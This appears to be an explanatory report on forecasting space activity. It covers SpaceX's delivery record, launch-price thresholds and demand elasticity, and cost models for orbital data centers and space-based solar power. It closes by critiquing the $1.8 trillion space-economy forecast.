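SpaceX has often delivered late what its competitors thought it would never deliver. In 2013 Richard Bowles, an executive at the European launch company Arianespace, called reusable rockets a dream. SpaceX landed a booster in 2015, flew one again in 2017, and now reuses them routinely. Dismissing reuse because SpaceX misses its deadlines would have been a much larger mistake than believing the deadlines. A delay factor corrects the announced date, but a forecaster needs an argument from physics, cost or demand to conclude that a project is impossible.

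Projects can also grow larger than announced. In January 2015 Musk proposed an internet constellation of about 4,000 satellites, with a first version in about five years. The service, Starlink, opened to the public less than a year late and had 11,177 active satellites by November 2026. Forecasts based on trends can be too low as well. Extrapolating the slow growth in payload before 2020 would have predicted only a quarter to a third of the 2025 tonnage in the University of Cambridge figures.

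Starlink is the most favorable case in the table, and it grew because SpaceX already had a working rocket and customers willing to pay. A city on the Moon has no working lander or obvious customers. But for satellites, a forecaster could reasonably push SpaceX's dates back while still allowing for more satellites than the company first announced.

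## Judging claims that cheaper launch will open new industries

Starlink found paying customers soon after its first satellites were working. Most other proposed uses of space have none yet, and their supporters usually expect customers to arrive once launch falls below some price per kilogram. Before including payloads for these uses in an estimate, a forecaster should find out how that price was derived and how earlier claims of the same kind turned out.

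### How to work out a threshold

The threshold is the launch cost at which a product from space costs the same as its rival on Earth. Suppose the rival costs E, and the space hardware for the same output costs H to build and weighs m kilograms. Then

threshold = (E − H) / m.

For example, Forethought estimates that a solar array like Starlink's would need to weigh 17.56 kilograms to supply chips in orbit with one kilowatt of continuous power, and would cost $1,198 to build. (Beaming the power to Earth would cost extra.) On the ground, the same supply from solar panels, batteries and a backup gas turbine costs $5,590. The threshold launch price is therefore (5,590 − 1,198) / 17.56, or $250 per kilogram.

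The formula holds everything except launch cost fixed, but changes in the other assumptions can shift the threshold substantially. Forethought's lighter array design, at about half the weight, raises the threshold to $574. Batteries at $50 per kilowatt-hour instead of $125 lower it to about $200. Lifetimes matter even more, because Forethought replaces the array after five years but compares its cost with the full purchase price of a plant on Earth that could run for 20. At an interest rate of 8%, only about 40% of that price covers the first five years, and counting only that share lowers the threshold to roughly $65.

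### Why spending can fall with the price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity ε, total spending on launch is proportional to

P^(1 − ε),

where P is the price. If ε is below 1, spending falls with the price. After a 75% price cut, customers have to buy four times as much just to spend what they spent before.

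In 1994 six American aerospace companies, working with NASA, studied how elastic launch demand was. The *Commercial Space Transportation Study* (1994) describes a widespread belief that a tenfold cut in launch costs would bring "the equivalent of a space industrial revolution", but says nobody had ever proved it. According to AS&T's *Future Space Transportation Study* (2000), the 1994 study generally concluded that demand is inelastic above about $600 per pound and elastic below that price.

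*ASCENT Study Final Report* (Webber, 2003) rejected the idea of any such "magic number". Webber and the consulting firm Futron examined 26 markets separately for NASA. They predicted that even after a 75% price cut, demand would not double within twenty years, so spending would fall by more than half.

They expected so little response because launch is usually a small part of what the final customer pays. If launch makes up a share s of the product's price, and demand for the product has elasticity η, then roughly

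launch elasticity = s × η.

For television, Webber put s at 0.7%, so even free launch would hardly change what viewers pay. The *Commercial Space Transportation Study* found government missions very sensitive to reliability but insensitive to launch costs, because the payload costs far more than the launch. Halving the price of a $65 million launch saves only 6% on a mission with a $500 million satellite. Tourism was the main market in which Webber expected lower prices to create a lot of demand.

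Launch costs then fell by almost as much as in Webber's test. Terzi and Nicoli (2024), in *Space possibilities for our grandchildren*, put the average at around $15,000 per kilogram in the early 2000s and $4,000 in 2023. They count 174 launches in 2022, while Webber had expected 70 to 80 a year at constant prices and nearly 100 in the most optimistic case. Tonnage grew faster than launches, perhaps four- or fivefold over the two decades, which would have raised total spending slightly. This suggests an elasticity just above 1, but the measurement is poor because much of the tonnage was Starlink's, for which SpaceX paid only its own costs, and some of the rest, such as Chinese government satellites, would have flown anyway.

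### The record since 1994

| Proposed industry | Threshold claimed | Price since reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New space markets in general | $600 per pound (about $2,800/kg in 2024 dollars) | $1,800/kg on Falcon Heavy, $3,200/kg on Falcon 9 | Traffic soared, mostly for communications |
| Satellite telephones and internet, 1990s | None; the plans assumed launch prices of the time | About $15,000/kg in the early 2000s | Bankruptcies and canceled plans |
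| Orbital tourism | $400,000 a ticket for 10,000 tourists a year | About $55 million a seat in 2022 | A few wealthy customers |
| Research and manufacturing in weightlessness | Under $1 million for a week's research | Roughly $2 million just to launch a small return capsule | Experiments and small batches |
| Platinum from asteroids | No single figure | As in the first row | No mining |

The 1994 threshold has come closest to being tested. Falcon Heavy's price at full load is well below $600 per pound after inflation, and Falcon 9's is close to it. Yet Terzi and Nicoli found that most of the additional activity was in telecommunications, defense and research, which were the main uses of space before prices fell.

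The satellite telephone company Iridium shows how little launch costs may matter. It put a working network of 66 satellites in orbit, began service in 1998 and went bankrupt within a year, after spending about $5 billion. Its handsets cost around $3,000 and calls cost several dollars a minute, while ordinary mobile phones were getting cheaper and reaching most of the places where its customers traveled. Even free launches wouldn't have solved these problems. Teledesic, which planned hundreds of satellites for internet service, stopped work in 2002. AS&T notes that several start-ups had been developing new rockets almost solely to launch such constellations, so they depended on two unproven businesses.

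The tourism figure comes from a survey of 2,000 Americans that AS&T cites. Tickets at $400,000 would have brought in $4 billion a year. But a Crew Dragon capsule weighs about 12 tonnes and carries four people, or three tonnes per passenger. For a $400,000 ticket to cover the launch, launch would have to cost less than $133 per kilogram, even if the capsule, the training and the recovery ships were free. The price of a seat has instead risen from the $20 million that Dennis Tito agreed to pay around 2000. The survey's demand curve may be right, but nobody has offered tickets at a price that would test it. For short flights to the edge of space, a forecast on the National Space Society's website is much lower, at $300 million to $1.6 billion over ten years.

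AS&T interviewed chipmakers about working in weightlessness and found that speed mattered as much as price. They would have paid up to $20 million for a research flight, but they wanted at least one a month, because a generation of chips lasted only 18 to 24 months and an orbital experiment took years to arrange. They saw little reason to manufacture in orbit, since about 95% of contamination came from their own tools and would have occurred there too. Some of their interest in orbital research came from expecting chips to stop working once features shrank below 30 nanometers, a limit that engineers on Earth got past with new transistor designs. AS&T was more hopeful about medicines and liver tissue, but in 2024 Terzi and Nicoli still listed making medicines in orbit as a proposal.

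### Platinum from asteroids

Hein, Matheson and Fries (2018), in *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining*, show why launch price has little effect on this business. Before operating and development costs, the profit per kilogram of spacecraft is

q × p − (b + l),

where q is the platinum brought home per kilogram of spacecraft, p the price of platinum, b the cost of building the spacecraft and l the cost of transporting it. They use a platinum price of $40,449 per kilogram. Suppose, for illustration, that a mining spacecraft costs $50,000 per kilogram to build and $3,000 to launch. It must then bring home 1.31 times its own mass in platinum to break even. With free launch it would still need 1.24 times.

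An asteroid mining company would also lower the price of platinum by selling it. Demand for platinum is inelastic, and Hein and colleagues assume that each extra kilogram supplied in a year cuts the price per kilogram by 50 to 60 cents. At 50 cents, the company's revenue peaks at about 40 tonnes and $0.8 billion a year if mines on Earth don't cut production. If they cut half a kilogram for each kilogram from space, the peak is $1.6 billion a year. The company would have to cover all its costs from this revenue, however cheap launch becomes.

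Asteroid water for use in space wouldn't oversupply a market on Earth, but it would have to compete with water launched from the ground, so cheaper launch makes it harder to sell. The two best-known asteroid mining start-ups of the 2010s, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, were sold in 2018 and 2019 without having mined anything.

### How far launch price explains Starlink

SpaceX's own cost of launching Falcon 9 had fallen but the list price hadn't, so Starlink can't be a response to falling prices. At list price, the 123 Starlink launches of 2025 would have cost about $8.6 billion. Su and colleagues' model implies that they cost SpaceX between $2 billion and $3.3 billion. A saving of more than $5 billion a year could well decide whether a young network survives.

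Cheap launch was probably necessary, but other things had to get cheaper too. Terzi and Nicoli cite an estimate that the overall cost performance of medium-resolution imaging satellites improved about 3,500-fold in 15 years, including gains from lighter designs, better manufacturing and launch. Average launch cost fell less than fourfold between the early 2000s and 2023. SpaceX also had to mass-produce its satellites and make antennas that households could afford. SpaceX was competing with cable to remote homes, which stayed expensive, whereas the alternative to Iridium's service kept improving.

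When judging any threshold claim, a forecaster should therefore ask what else has to become cheap and how much the Earth-based alternative will improve by then.

### Forethought's cost model for orbital data centers

Forethought's model is the most developed current claim that cheaper launch will create an industry. It compares the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years in different cases, each of which includes $25.6 billion of computing hardware.

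| Scenario | Total, $ billion | Excluding computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Earth, off-grid with batteries | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Earth, off-grid with solar and gas | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg, servers 17% lighter | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg, servers 54% lighter | 30.3 | 4.7 |

This comparison spreads the cost of construction on Earth over 20 years, which the $250 threshold for power does not. Orbit becomes competitive at a launch price of about $100 per kilogram, where it is 5% cheaper than the best option on the ground. Even at $50 it saves only 18%, because the computing hardware costs the same in orbit as on the ground.

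The rows differ in more than launch cost. Forethought's fleet scenarios imply about 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt. At that weight, cutting launch cost from $250 to $100 per kilogram saves $6 billion to $8.5 billion, depending on how many replacements SpaceX has to launch. The total falls by $13.2 billion, so the rest of the saving must come from lighter or cheaper hardware.

The cost of building the satellites is the weakest part of the claim. If the $100 scenario uses satellites of that weight, the $9.4 billion leaves only about $65 per kilogram after launch to build everything except the computers. Halving the weight raises this to about $230. Forethought elsewhere puts the cost of replacing a satellite in the low millions of dollars. Even $1 million for a Starlink V3, which weighs about 1.7 tonnes, would be about $600 per kilogram.

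*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev 2026) focuses on this problem. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that the satellites would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, and uses a cost of $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt for power, cooling and buildings on Earth. To match that cost at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching the satellites can together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, with nothing left for ground links or operations. Each additional $100 per kilogram adds $4 billion per gigawatt, more than twice orbit's advantage in Forethought's $100 scenario.

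The cost of launch also depends on who is buying it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that customers would pay just under $250 per kilogram if each part of Starship flies ten times and SpaceX keeps a 75% margin. SpaceX could then build orbital data centers at or below Forethought's $100 launch cost, while Google would face the $250 scenario for the same flights and lose money compared with building on Earth.

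### Failed chips, heat and bandwidth

A technician can replace a failed chip on Earth but not in orbit, where the solar panels and radiators that served it are left unused. Forethought takes a failure rate of 9% a year from a cluster of 16,384 chips run by Meta. At that rate, 1 − 0.91⁵, or 38%, of the computing is gone after five years, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of launch and of everything except the chips. It leaves out the chips because an operator on Earth would have to buy replacements too.

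The failure rate in orbit is unknown. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. If each had permanently disabled one chip, 17% of the chips would have failed per year and 61% over five years. Radiation may add failures, though Google's tests are encouraging. Its chips' memory first showed irregularities at nearly three times the dose expected over five years behind shielding at around 550 km, and no chip failed permanently at 20 times the expected five-year dose.

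Cooling looks less serious than people often assume. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and a surface at absolute temperature T radiates

ε × σ × T⁴

per square meter, where σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface emits. Allowing for sunlight and heat from the Earth, Forethought calculates that a two-sided panel sheds 633 watts per square meter at 20°C and 866 at 40°C. One gigawatt would need 1.2 to 1.6 square kilometers of panels, spread over thousands of satellites.

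How much the radiators would weigh is still uncertain. Forethought expects carbon-fiber radiators to shed at least 175 watts of heat per kilogram, compared with about 13 on the International Space Station. Turyshev's design would shed about 80. With radiators like the space station's, Forethought's $100 scenario would cost about $3.5 billion more, making it more expensive than two of the three options on Earth.

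Bandwidth limits what orbital data centers could do. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want about 10,000, so they propose flying satellites 100 to 200 meters apart, because a laser beam spreads out less over a short distance. In a laboratory they reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction. Answering users' requests is easier, since each request can run on its own. Turyshev considers the most credible early uses to be processing data that is already in space and computing inside communications networks. General computing for users on Earth also needs enough capacity in the links to the ground, despite clouds and busy receiving stations.

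### News from late 2026

On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation of up to one million data center satellites. The satellites would be 70 to 75 meters across and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX must have the first in orbit by November 2033 and finish the constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

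The license is weak evidence that SpaceX will build the constellation. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) notes that SpaceX posted no bond and that the FCC declined to judge whether the business would be profitable. The FCC accepted the debris plan only for satellites below 600 km, but SpaceX wants to put nearly all of them higher. Forethought estimates that the yearly radiation dose at 800 km is roughly ten times the dose at 550 km, and expects chips at 800 km to degrade within a year or two even with shielding.

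Canales expects a pilot fleet at most and cites four independent cost models that put orbital computing at 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, which had asked the FCC to reject the license. But Forethought's own model gives a similar result if the launch cost is raised from $250 to $1,500, the figure Forethought uses for the present. Orbital computing would then cost about three times as much as a grid-connected data center. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how cheap Starship will become.

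The hardware is making progress. On 1 October, Google launched a prototype satellite carrying four of its AI chips to measure how radiation, heat and physical stress affect them (Xinhua, *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space*, 2026). By the end of the month, the satellite had returned an AI model's response, which Beals calls the first from a data-center-class chip of this type in orbit (*We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, 2026). On 1 December, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026). Other companies' satellites may also use it (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026).

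These projects make it more likely that the chips will work, but four chips are too few to establish a failure rate for a fleet, and none of this news includes the cost of a finished satellite. Forethought thinks orbital data centers probably won't be a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could take much of the new capacity in the 2030s. For that to happen in the 2030s, satellites would have to become far cheaper, and so far there is much less evidence for that than for cheaper launch.

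### What advanced AI does to both sides

Advanced AI would increase the demand for computing, and some obstacles to building data centers on Earth get worse with scale. Forethought reports waits of up to five years for a grid connection in parts of the United States, and $98 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by mid-2025. A satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies instead. If an AI company would earn billions from getting a gigawatt of capacity one year earlier, it might pay the extra cost of orbit. But xAI got its Memphis data center running in 122 days by bringing in its own gas generators, so speed alone is not yet a reason to build in space.

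AI would improve data centers on the ground too, since the same engineers and robots that make satellites cheaply could make batteries and solar farms cheaply. Land isn't a tight limit at first. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of solar-powered data centers would take 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers, less than the area of Connecticut. At the same ratio, 10,000 gigawatts would take 500,000 to a million square kilometers, and the case for orbit would be much stronger.

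Faster progress in chips could hurt orbital data centers, because their operators can't upgrade them. Turyshev multiplies the cost of orbital infrastructure by

(λ + g)T / (1 − e^(−(λ + g)T)),

where λ is the yearly rate at which satellites fail, g the yearly rate at which new chips make old ones obsolete, and T the planned life. With λ at 0.10 and T at five years, the factor is 1.27 if chips never become obsolete and 1.93 if g is 0.20. If AI doubled g to 0.40, it would be 2.7. An operator on Earth also has to buy the new chips but can put them in the same building. Robots that replaced chips in orbit would remove much of this disadvantage.

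Cheaper chips would have the opposite effect. If AI cut the cost of computing hardware to a fifth, power, cooling and launch would make up most of the total cost, so Forethought's $50 scenario would be 40% cheaper than the best option on Earth instead of 18%.

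## Working out when solar power from space would pay

Space-based solar power would collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy down to the electricity grid. Peter Glaser proposed it in 1968. It matters to forecasts of space expansion because it could use almost any amount of launch capacity. *Space-Based Solar Power* (Rodgers, Gertsen and colleagues, 2024), a report for NASA, examines two designs, the lighter of which weighs about 5,900 tonnes and delivers 2 gigawatts. Replacing a tenth of American generating capacity with satellites of the lighter design would take about 340,000 tonnes, more than a century of launches at the 2025 rate. Whether anyone launches them depends mainly on how much their electricity costs compared with electricity generated on the ground.

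### From sunlight to the grid

Most designs use geostationary orbit, nearly 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above one spot on the equator and spends less than 1% of its time in the Earth's shadow. Solar cells make electricity, amplifiers turn it into microwaves, and a large antenna beams them to the ground. The receiver, called a rectenna, is a field several kilometers across, filled with small antennas that turn the microwaves back into electricity. Microwaves below 10 gigahertz lose at most about 2% of their energy in the atmosphere, even in bad weather.

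In a study for the British government, *Feasibility of Small-Scale Space Based Solar Power (SBSP) Systems*, Baxter, Ward and White (2026) list the efficiency that designers claim for each stage but did not check the claims. The table shows a small design by the British company Space Solar, as it might be in 2040, and NASA's lighter design, which uses a swarm of mirrors to direct sunlight onto the cells.

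| Stage | Space Solar, small | NASA, mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight to electricity | 37% | 35% |
| Electricity to microwave beam | 69% | 57% |
| Passage through the atmosphere | 98% | 98% |
| Beam caught by the receiver | 64% | 74% |
| Microwaves to grid electricity | 95% | 90% |
| End to end | 15% | 13% |

The end-to-end efficiency is the product of the efficiencies of the stages. Beaming alone loses 59% of the electricity generated in orbit in the first design and 63% in the second. Space panels can still outperform panels on the ground because they are almost always in sunlight. Che, Liu and He (2025), in *Assess Space-Based Solar Power in European-Scale Power System Decarbonization*, calculate that a square meter of panel in the mirror design produces 4.8 times as much electricity in a year as one on the ground.

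The beam also spreads as it travels. The width of the spot it makes is roughly

2.44 × λ × d / D,

where λ is the wavelength, d the distance and D the width of the transmitting antenna. At 5.8 gigahertz, a common choice, λ is 5.2 centimeters. From geostationary orbit, an antenna one kilometer wide makes a spot 4.5 km across, and a 100-meter antenna makes one of 45 km, which is far too faint to be worth collecting. A company therefore can't start with a small geostationary satellite and add to it as customers arrive.

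Space Solar avoids this by flying its satellites lower, in an elliptical orbit between 556 and 7,821 km up. The satellites move across the sky, so the plan needs four of them and three receivers, in Scotland, Canada and Japan. Each satellite delivers power only 54% of the time.

The claimed weights are harder to believe than the efficiencies. Space Solar's whole satellite is supposed to weigh 1.9 kilograms per kilowatt delivered. Each delivered kilowatt requires 2.4 kilowatts of electricity in orbit, and by Forethought's figures, a Starlink-type solar array producing that much power would alone weigh about 43 kilograms. Even Forethought's lighter array would weigh about 21 kilograms.

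### The cost of a megawatt-hour

The levelized cost of energy is the lifetime cost of a power source divided by the energy it delivers, with later years counting for less. In dollars per megawatt-hour it is

1,000 × [m × (kL + h) + G] × (a + o) / (8,760 × u).

Here m is the satellite's mass per delivered kilowatt, L the launch cost per kilogram to low Earth orbit, k the extra factor for reaching the working orbit, h the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, and G the cost per kilowatt of receivers and everything else. The share of the year in which a satellite delivers power is u, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Running costs each year are a share o of the investment. The yearly repayment, a, depends on the return r that investors require and the lifetime n in years:

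a = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)).

Baxter and colleagues' inputs for the 2040 version, converted to dollars, are m = 1.9, k = 1.5, h = $505, G = $2,380, o = 0.4%, r = 9%, n = 15 and u = 54%. Adding 4% because the panels fade with age gives:

| Launch cost per kg | Launch | Building satellites | Receivers and other costs | Total per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $121 | $27 | $67 | $215 |
| $200 | $16 | $27 | $67 | $110 |
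| $50 | $4 | $27 | $67 | $98 |

At $1,500 per kilogram, launch makes up more than half of the total cost. Below about $340, launch costs less than building the satellites, and at $50 it adds little to the total. Even if launch were free, the cost would still be $94, nearly half of it for the three receivers, which cover 13.4 square kilometers each.

Even that $94 depends on hardware costing only $505 per kilogram. Baxter and colleagues estimate that Starlink satellites, which are mass-produced, cost $770 to $1,100 per kilogram. If the solar power satellites weighed ten times as much but cost no more to build, the electricity would cost $255 per megawatt-hour with launch at $200 per kilogram, and $135 with launch at $50.

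### Why the studies disagree

The first big study, by the US government in the late 1970s, planned satellites delivering 300 gigawatts in total. Rodgers and colleagues report an estimate from that period of $1 trillion for a demonstration alone. Virtus Solis, a company that wants to build such satellites, argues in its *Survey of Space Based Solar Power (SBSP)* (2024) that launch has become at least a hundred times cheaper since 1980. Terzi and Nicoli's averages show that launch costs fell only about fivefold.

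In NASA's 2024 baseline, Rodgers and colleagues estimated that electricity would cost $610 per megawatt-hour from the mirror design and $1,590 from a simpler flat-panel design, compared with $20 to $50 for low-carbon power on the ground in 2050. They assumed that each Starship launch would cost $100 million. Twelve of every thirteen launches would carry only the propellant needed to get the thirteenth's payload to geostationary orbit. They assumed the hardware would last ten years, so NASA would have to launch the whole system three times in 30 years. Launch made up 71% of the mirror design's cost, but even with free launch its electricity would cost about $180 per megawatt-hour.

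Advocates objected strongly to NASA's assumptions. The Space Review quotes John Mankins, whose concept was the basis for the mirror design, as saying NASA "took the very worst possible combination of parameters". The National Space Society complained that the baseline left out ion engines, which could raise the satellites to their final orbit without all the refueling flights, and that the ten-year life was too short. Freethink's *NASA lays out the path to space-based solar power* contrasts NASA's launch cost of $1,000 per kilogram with the $300 to $500 used by the European Space Agency (ESA) and the $200 SpaceX hopes for.

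The critics have a good point about ion engines, since satellites have used them for such transfers for over a decade. But Rodgers and colleagues (NASA, 2024) tested these changes. Ion engines cut the mirror design's cost by 63%, launches at $10 million each cut it by 64%, and a 15-year life cut it by 26%. No single change brought it below $200. In the study's appendix, a case using more of today's costs and abilities had a cost 5.3 times higher than the baseline.

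Rodgers and colleagues got down to $30 or $40 by combining six improvements: launch at half the price, ion engines, longer-lasting hardware, 50%-efficient solar cells, much cheaper robots and faster learning in the factory. If each had an independent 70% chance of succeeding, the chance of all six succeeding would be 12%.

The studies also differ in the return they assume investors will want, which matters a lot when nearly all the spending comes before the first sale.

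| Case | Launch cost per kg | Yearly return | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, baseline | $1,000 | 3% | $610 |
| NASA, six improvements | $500 | 3% | $30–40 |
| The same, with a higher return | $500 | 9% | about $50 |
| Baxter and colleagues, 2030 | $1,400 | 20% | $690 |
| Baxter and colleagues, 2040 | $980 | 9% | $156 |

A 3% return is too low for a technology nobody has built. The British rates are more realistic, although Space Solar was a partner in that study and supplied many of its cost figures. The study also uses two different figures for the share of time each satellite delivers power, 60% in its cost model and 54% in its energy totals. Using 54% in the cost model raises the 2040 figure from $156 to about $173.

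According to pv magazine's *Space based solar could be competitive by 2040, UK government finds* (2026), the British results suggest space solar could compete with nuclear and tidal power, which are both expensive. London Economics' *What can Space do for Europe's future energy security?* estimates a net benefit to Europe of more than €180 billion, mostly from not having to pay for conventional energy. The benefit would be smaller if cheap ground solar and batteries had already replaced much of that energy.

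### What steady power is worth to a grid

Levelized cost gives a megawatt-hour the same value at noon in July as on a windless January night, so it understates the value of power that is nearly always on. Che and colleagues added NASA's designs to a model of Europe's grid in 2050 and used it to find the cheapest mix. The mirror design lowered the cost of the whole system by 7% to 15%. *Space-based solar could deliver 80% of Europe's renewable energy needs* (Jones, 2025) puts the saving at up to €35.9 billion a year. The mirror design also displaced up to 80% of wind and solar power and cut battery use by more than 70%. The flat-panel design was never part of the cheapest mix.

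They also found that the mirror design becomes worth using when its price per kilowatt falls to 14 times that of ground panels, and becomes the main source at nine times. These thresholds are stricter than they sound, because a ground panel's output averages only 15% to 30% of its maximum, while the satellite's averages 99.7%. Nine times the price per kilowatt is therefore only 1.4 to 2.7 times the price per megawatt-hour.

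The savings depend on all six of NASA's improvements succeeding and on investors accepting a 3% return. At NASA's baseline costs, the model added no space solar.

Baxter and colleagues find a smaller benefit for Britain, about £21 per megawatt-hour, and it depends on where the receiver is. The grid could use the power 99% of the time if the receiver were near London, but 75% of the time if it were in Aberdeen, where there isn't enough transmission capacity to carry the power south.

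They suggest starting with customers who already pay a lot for electricity, such as polar research stations. But they estimate that space solar could supply only 0.06 terawatt-hours a year to all polar stations combined, while one constellation would produce about 1 terawatt-hour. An arithmetic error makes their estimate for small island nations, their largest market, a thousand times too high. The corrected figure is 0.77 terawatt-hours a year, which is also less than one constellation would produce.

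### Tests and plans

In 2023, Caltech became the first to beam power from orbit to the ground, but on a very small scale. A team at Xidian University in China can send power 100 meters through the air, according to Ling's *The Chinese scientists hoping to use a space solar plant* (2026). Exterra JSC's *Is Space-Based Solar Power Ready for Prime Time?* gives China's timetable as a megawatt-class station by 2030 and a gigawatt plant by 2050. Nobody has yet measured the end-to-end efficiency of a full system in orbit.

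Data centers are the new customers for solar power from space. Foust (2026), in *Can data centers close the case for space-based solar power?*, describes an agreement for the American startup Overview Energy to supply up to one gigawatt to Meta. Overview wants to shine infrared lasers from geostationary orbit onto existing solar farms at night. This would avoid building receivers, the largest cost in the worked example once launch is cheap, though clouds would block the beam. The company has aimed a beam at a ground receiver from an aircraft. It plans to fly a test payload in 2027 and a demonstration satellite in 2028, and to begin service as soon as 2030. If the wait is 1.8 times as long as planned, the median for finished space projects, service would start around 2034.

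Virtus Solis has a deal to sell 100 megawatts to a data center startup, and AHP Systems, a Caltech spin-off, is planning systems of the same size. Space Solar expects its first 30-megawatt product in 2029, according to Physics World, but this would need a working Starship. The Pentagon is also interested in space solar power for remote sites and has chosen the company Katalyst for a demonstration (Jewett (2026), in *Katalyst to Demo Space-Based Power Beaming for Pentagon Energy Investment Program*).

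Reflect Orbital has a simpler plan to light up solar farms after dark with orbiting mirrors. In July 2026 it got permission for its first satellite and planned to launch it that year (Wall, 2026, *Reflect Orbital just got permission to launch its 1st space mirror*). By November the launch had slipped to 2027 (David, 2026, *Reflect Orbital wants to launch thousands of sunlight-beaming mirrors to space*).

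These agreements show that data center companies will consider paying for the power if it arrives, but not that anyone can deliver it at a price the companies would accept.

### Why using the power in orbit pays first

Dan Kammen, an energy professor at Johns Hopkins University, told Foust's conference audience that he used to think space solar would never beat ground solar and batteries because they were getting cheaper so fast. Falling launch prices changed his mind. The worked example suggests his original worry still holds, since most of the cost of space solar remains even after launch becomes cheap.

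Solar power on the ground is also getting cheaper. If the cost of solar panels keeps falling by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles, and that happens every three years, panels will cost around 65% less by 2040. Some of that progress would make solar power satellites cheaper too, but their builders also have to pay for transmitters, receivers and work in orbit.

An orbital data center avoids several of these costs by sending down data instead of power. Forethought estimates that solar electricity in orbit would cost $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour with launch at $50 per kilogram. If beaming loses 59% of it, each megawatt-hour delivered to the ground costs $61 to $109, excluding the transmitter and receiver. Adding about $45 for receivers, as in the worked example, raises that to $106 to $154. A data center satellite can also fly in low orbit and be useful at almost any size.

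This is why power used in orbit can break even with off-grid solar at Forethought's launch figure of $250 per kilogram. Even with free launch, power from Space Solar's 2040 design would cost $94, compared with the $20 to $50 that Rodgers and colleagues expect for ground power, so no launch price would let it break even. Making panels from lunar material wouldn't change that, because it mainly saves on launch.

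### Cheap robots in orbit and on the ground

AGI could make robotic labor very cheap, which would remove a large cost of assembly in orbit. NASA budgets $10.9 billion for the robots that would assemble the mirror design. That is more than the cost of the 1.46 million modules they would put together, which is about $7 billion by NASA's learning curve.

Suppose AI cuts every cost in the worked example except launch to a fifth. If launch costs $50 per kilogram, the electricity would then cost $23 per megawatt-hour. That looks competitive with the projected cost of ground power in NASA's comparison, but if AI also cut that cost to a fifth, ground power would be cheaper, at $4 to $10 per megawatt-hour.

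Space solar becomes more competitive with ground solar only if its costs fall by a larger factor. They might, because solar panels are already mass-produced and there is less labor left to save in making them, while nobody has built a large structure in orbit with robots. But the worked example already assumes satellites cheaper per kilogram than Starlink's, so it already includes part of that cost reduction.

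Ground solar's land use favors space solar only if the satellites are large. The table compares the land needed per kilowatt of average power, using Forethought's estimate for solar-powered data centers on the ground.

| Source | Square meters per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Ground solar | 50–100 |
| Space Solar, small design | about 270 |
| Space Solar, large design | about 54 |
| NASA, mirrors | about 14 |

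Space Universities Network's *Industry Case Study* claims that space solar would need 40% as much land as ground solar. That is plausible for a large geostationary system but wrong for the small one, whose beam is spread too thinly. Farmers could use some of the land under the receivers. In an economy using 100 terawatts, about five times the world's current energy use, solar farms could cover an area as large as the United States.

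Waste heat is a drawback of beaming power to Earth. Nearly all the electricity people use ends up as heat. A solar farm mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, whereas a satellite's beam brings in energy that would have missed the Earth. Adding about 510 terawatts would heat the planet by one watt per square meter, enough to warm it by roughly 0.3°C before climate feedbacks. Energy use would reach that level from today's 20 terawatts in fewer than five doublings, which would take about 160 years at 2% growth a year but less than five years if it doubled every year. An economy growing that fast would have a reason to move its power-hungry industry into orbit, where the heat wouldn't warm the Earth, even if beaming electricity down had become cheap.

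## Reading forecasts of the size of the space economy

Forecasters often combine launch, satellites and everything people do with them into one figure, the size of the "space economy". The best-known forecast, from *Space* (World Economic Forum and McKinsey, 2024), is that this figure will grow from $630 billion in 2023 to $1.8 trillion in 2035. *Old Space, New Space* (Gaetani and Whalley, 2026), an economics paper about patents, repeats the forecast on its first page as background. Much of the money would go to companies that never launch anything, so the forecast does not imply that activity in space will nearly triple.

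### What the $1.8 trillion contains

The Forum and McKinsey divide the total into a "backbone", which is the revenue of companies that provide space hardware and services, and a "reach", which is what other industries earn with the help of satellites. The two were about equal in 2023. The Forum and McKinsey expect the backbone to grow 7% a year and the reach 11%, for an average of 9%.

| Part of the total | 2023, $ billion | 2035, $ billion |
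|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, vehicle-sharing and delivery apps | 172 | 698 |
| Government space programs, civil and military | 125 | 320 |
| Satellite television | 98 | 103 |
| Navigation chips and software | 47 | 120 |
| Commercial launch | 13 | 32 |
| Commercial satellites | 4 | 12 |
| Everything else | 171 | 505 |
| Total | 630 | 1,790 |

The apps in the first row account for 45% of the forecast growth. The argument for including them is that Uber could never have grown so large without satellite navigation. The Forum and McKinsey leave out the value of the trips and meals but count all the revenue the platforms keep. But they attribute only 1% to 2% of robotaxi revenue to satellites, because those cars also navigate with many other sensors. Applying 2% to the apps as well would reduce the 2035 total to about $1.1 trillion. Under the current method, the space economy would appear to shrink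 if robotaxis replaced human drivers, even if the satellites stayed the same.

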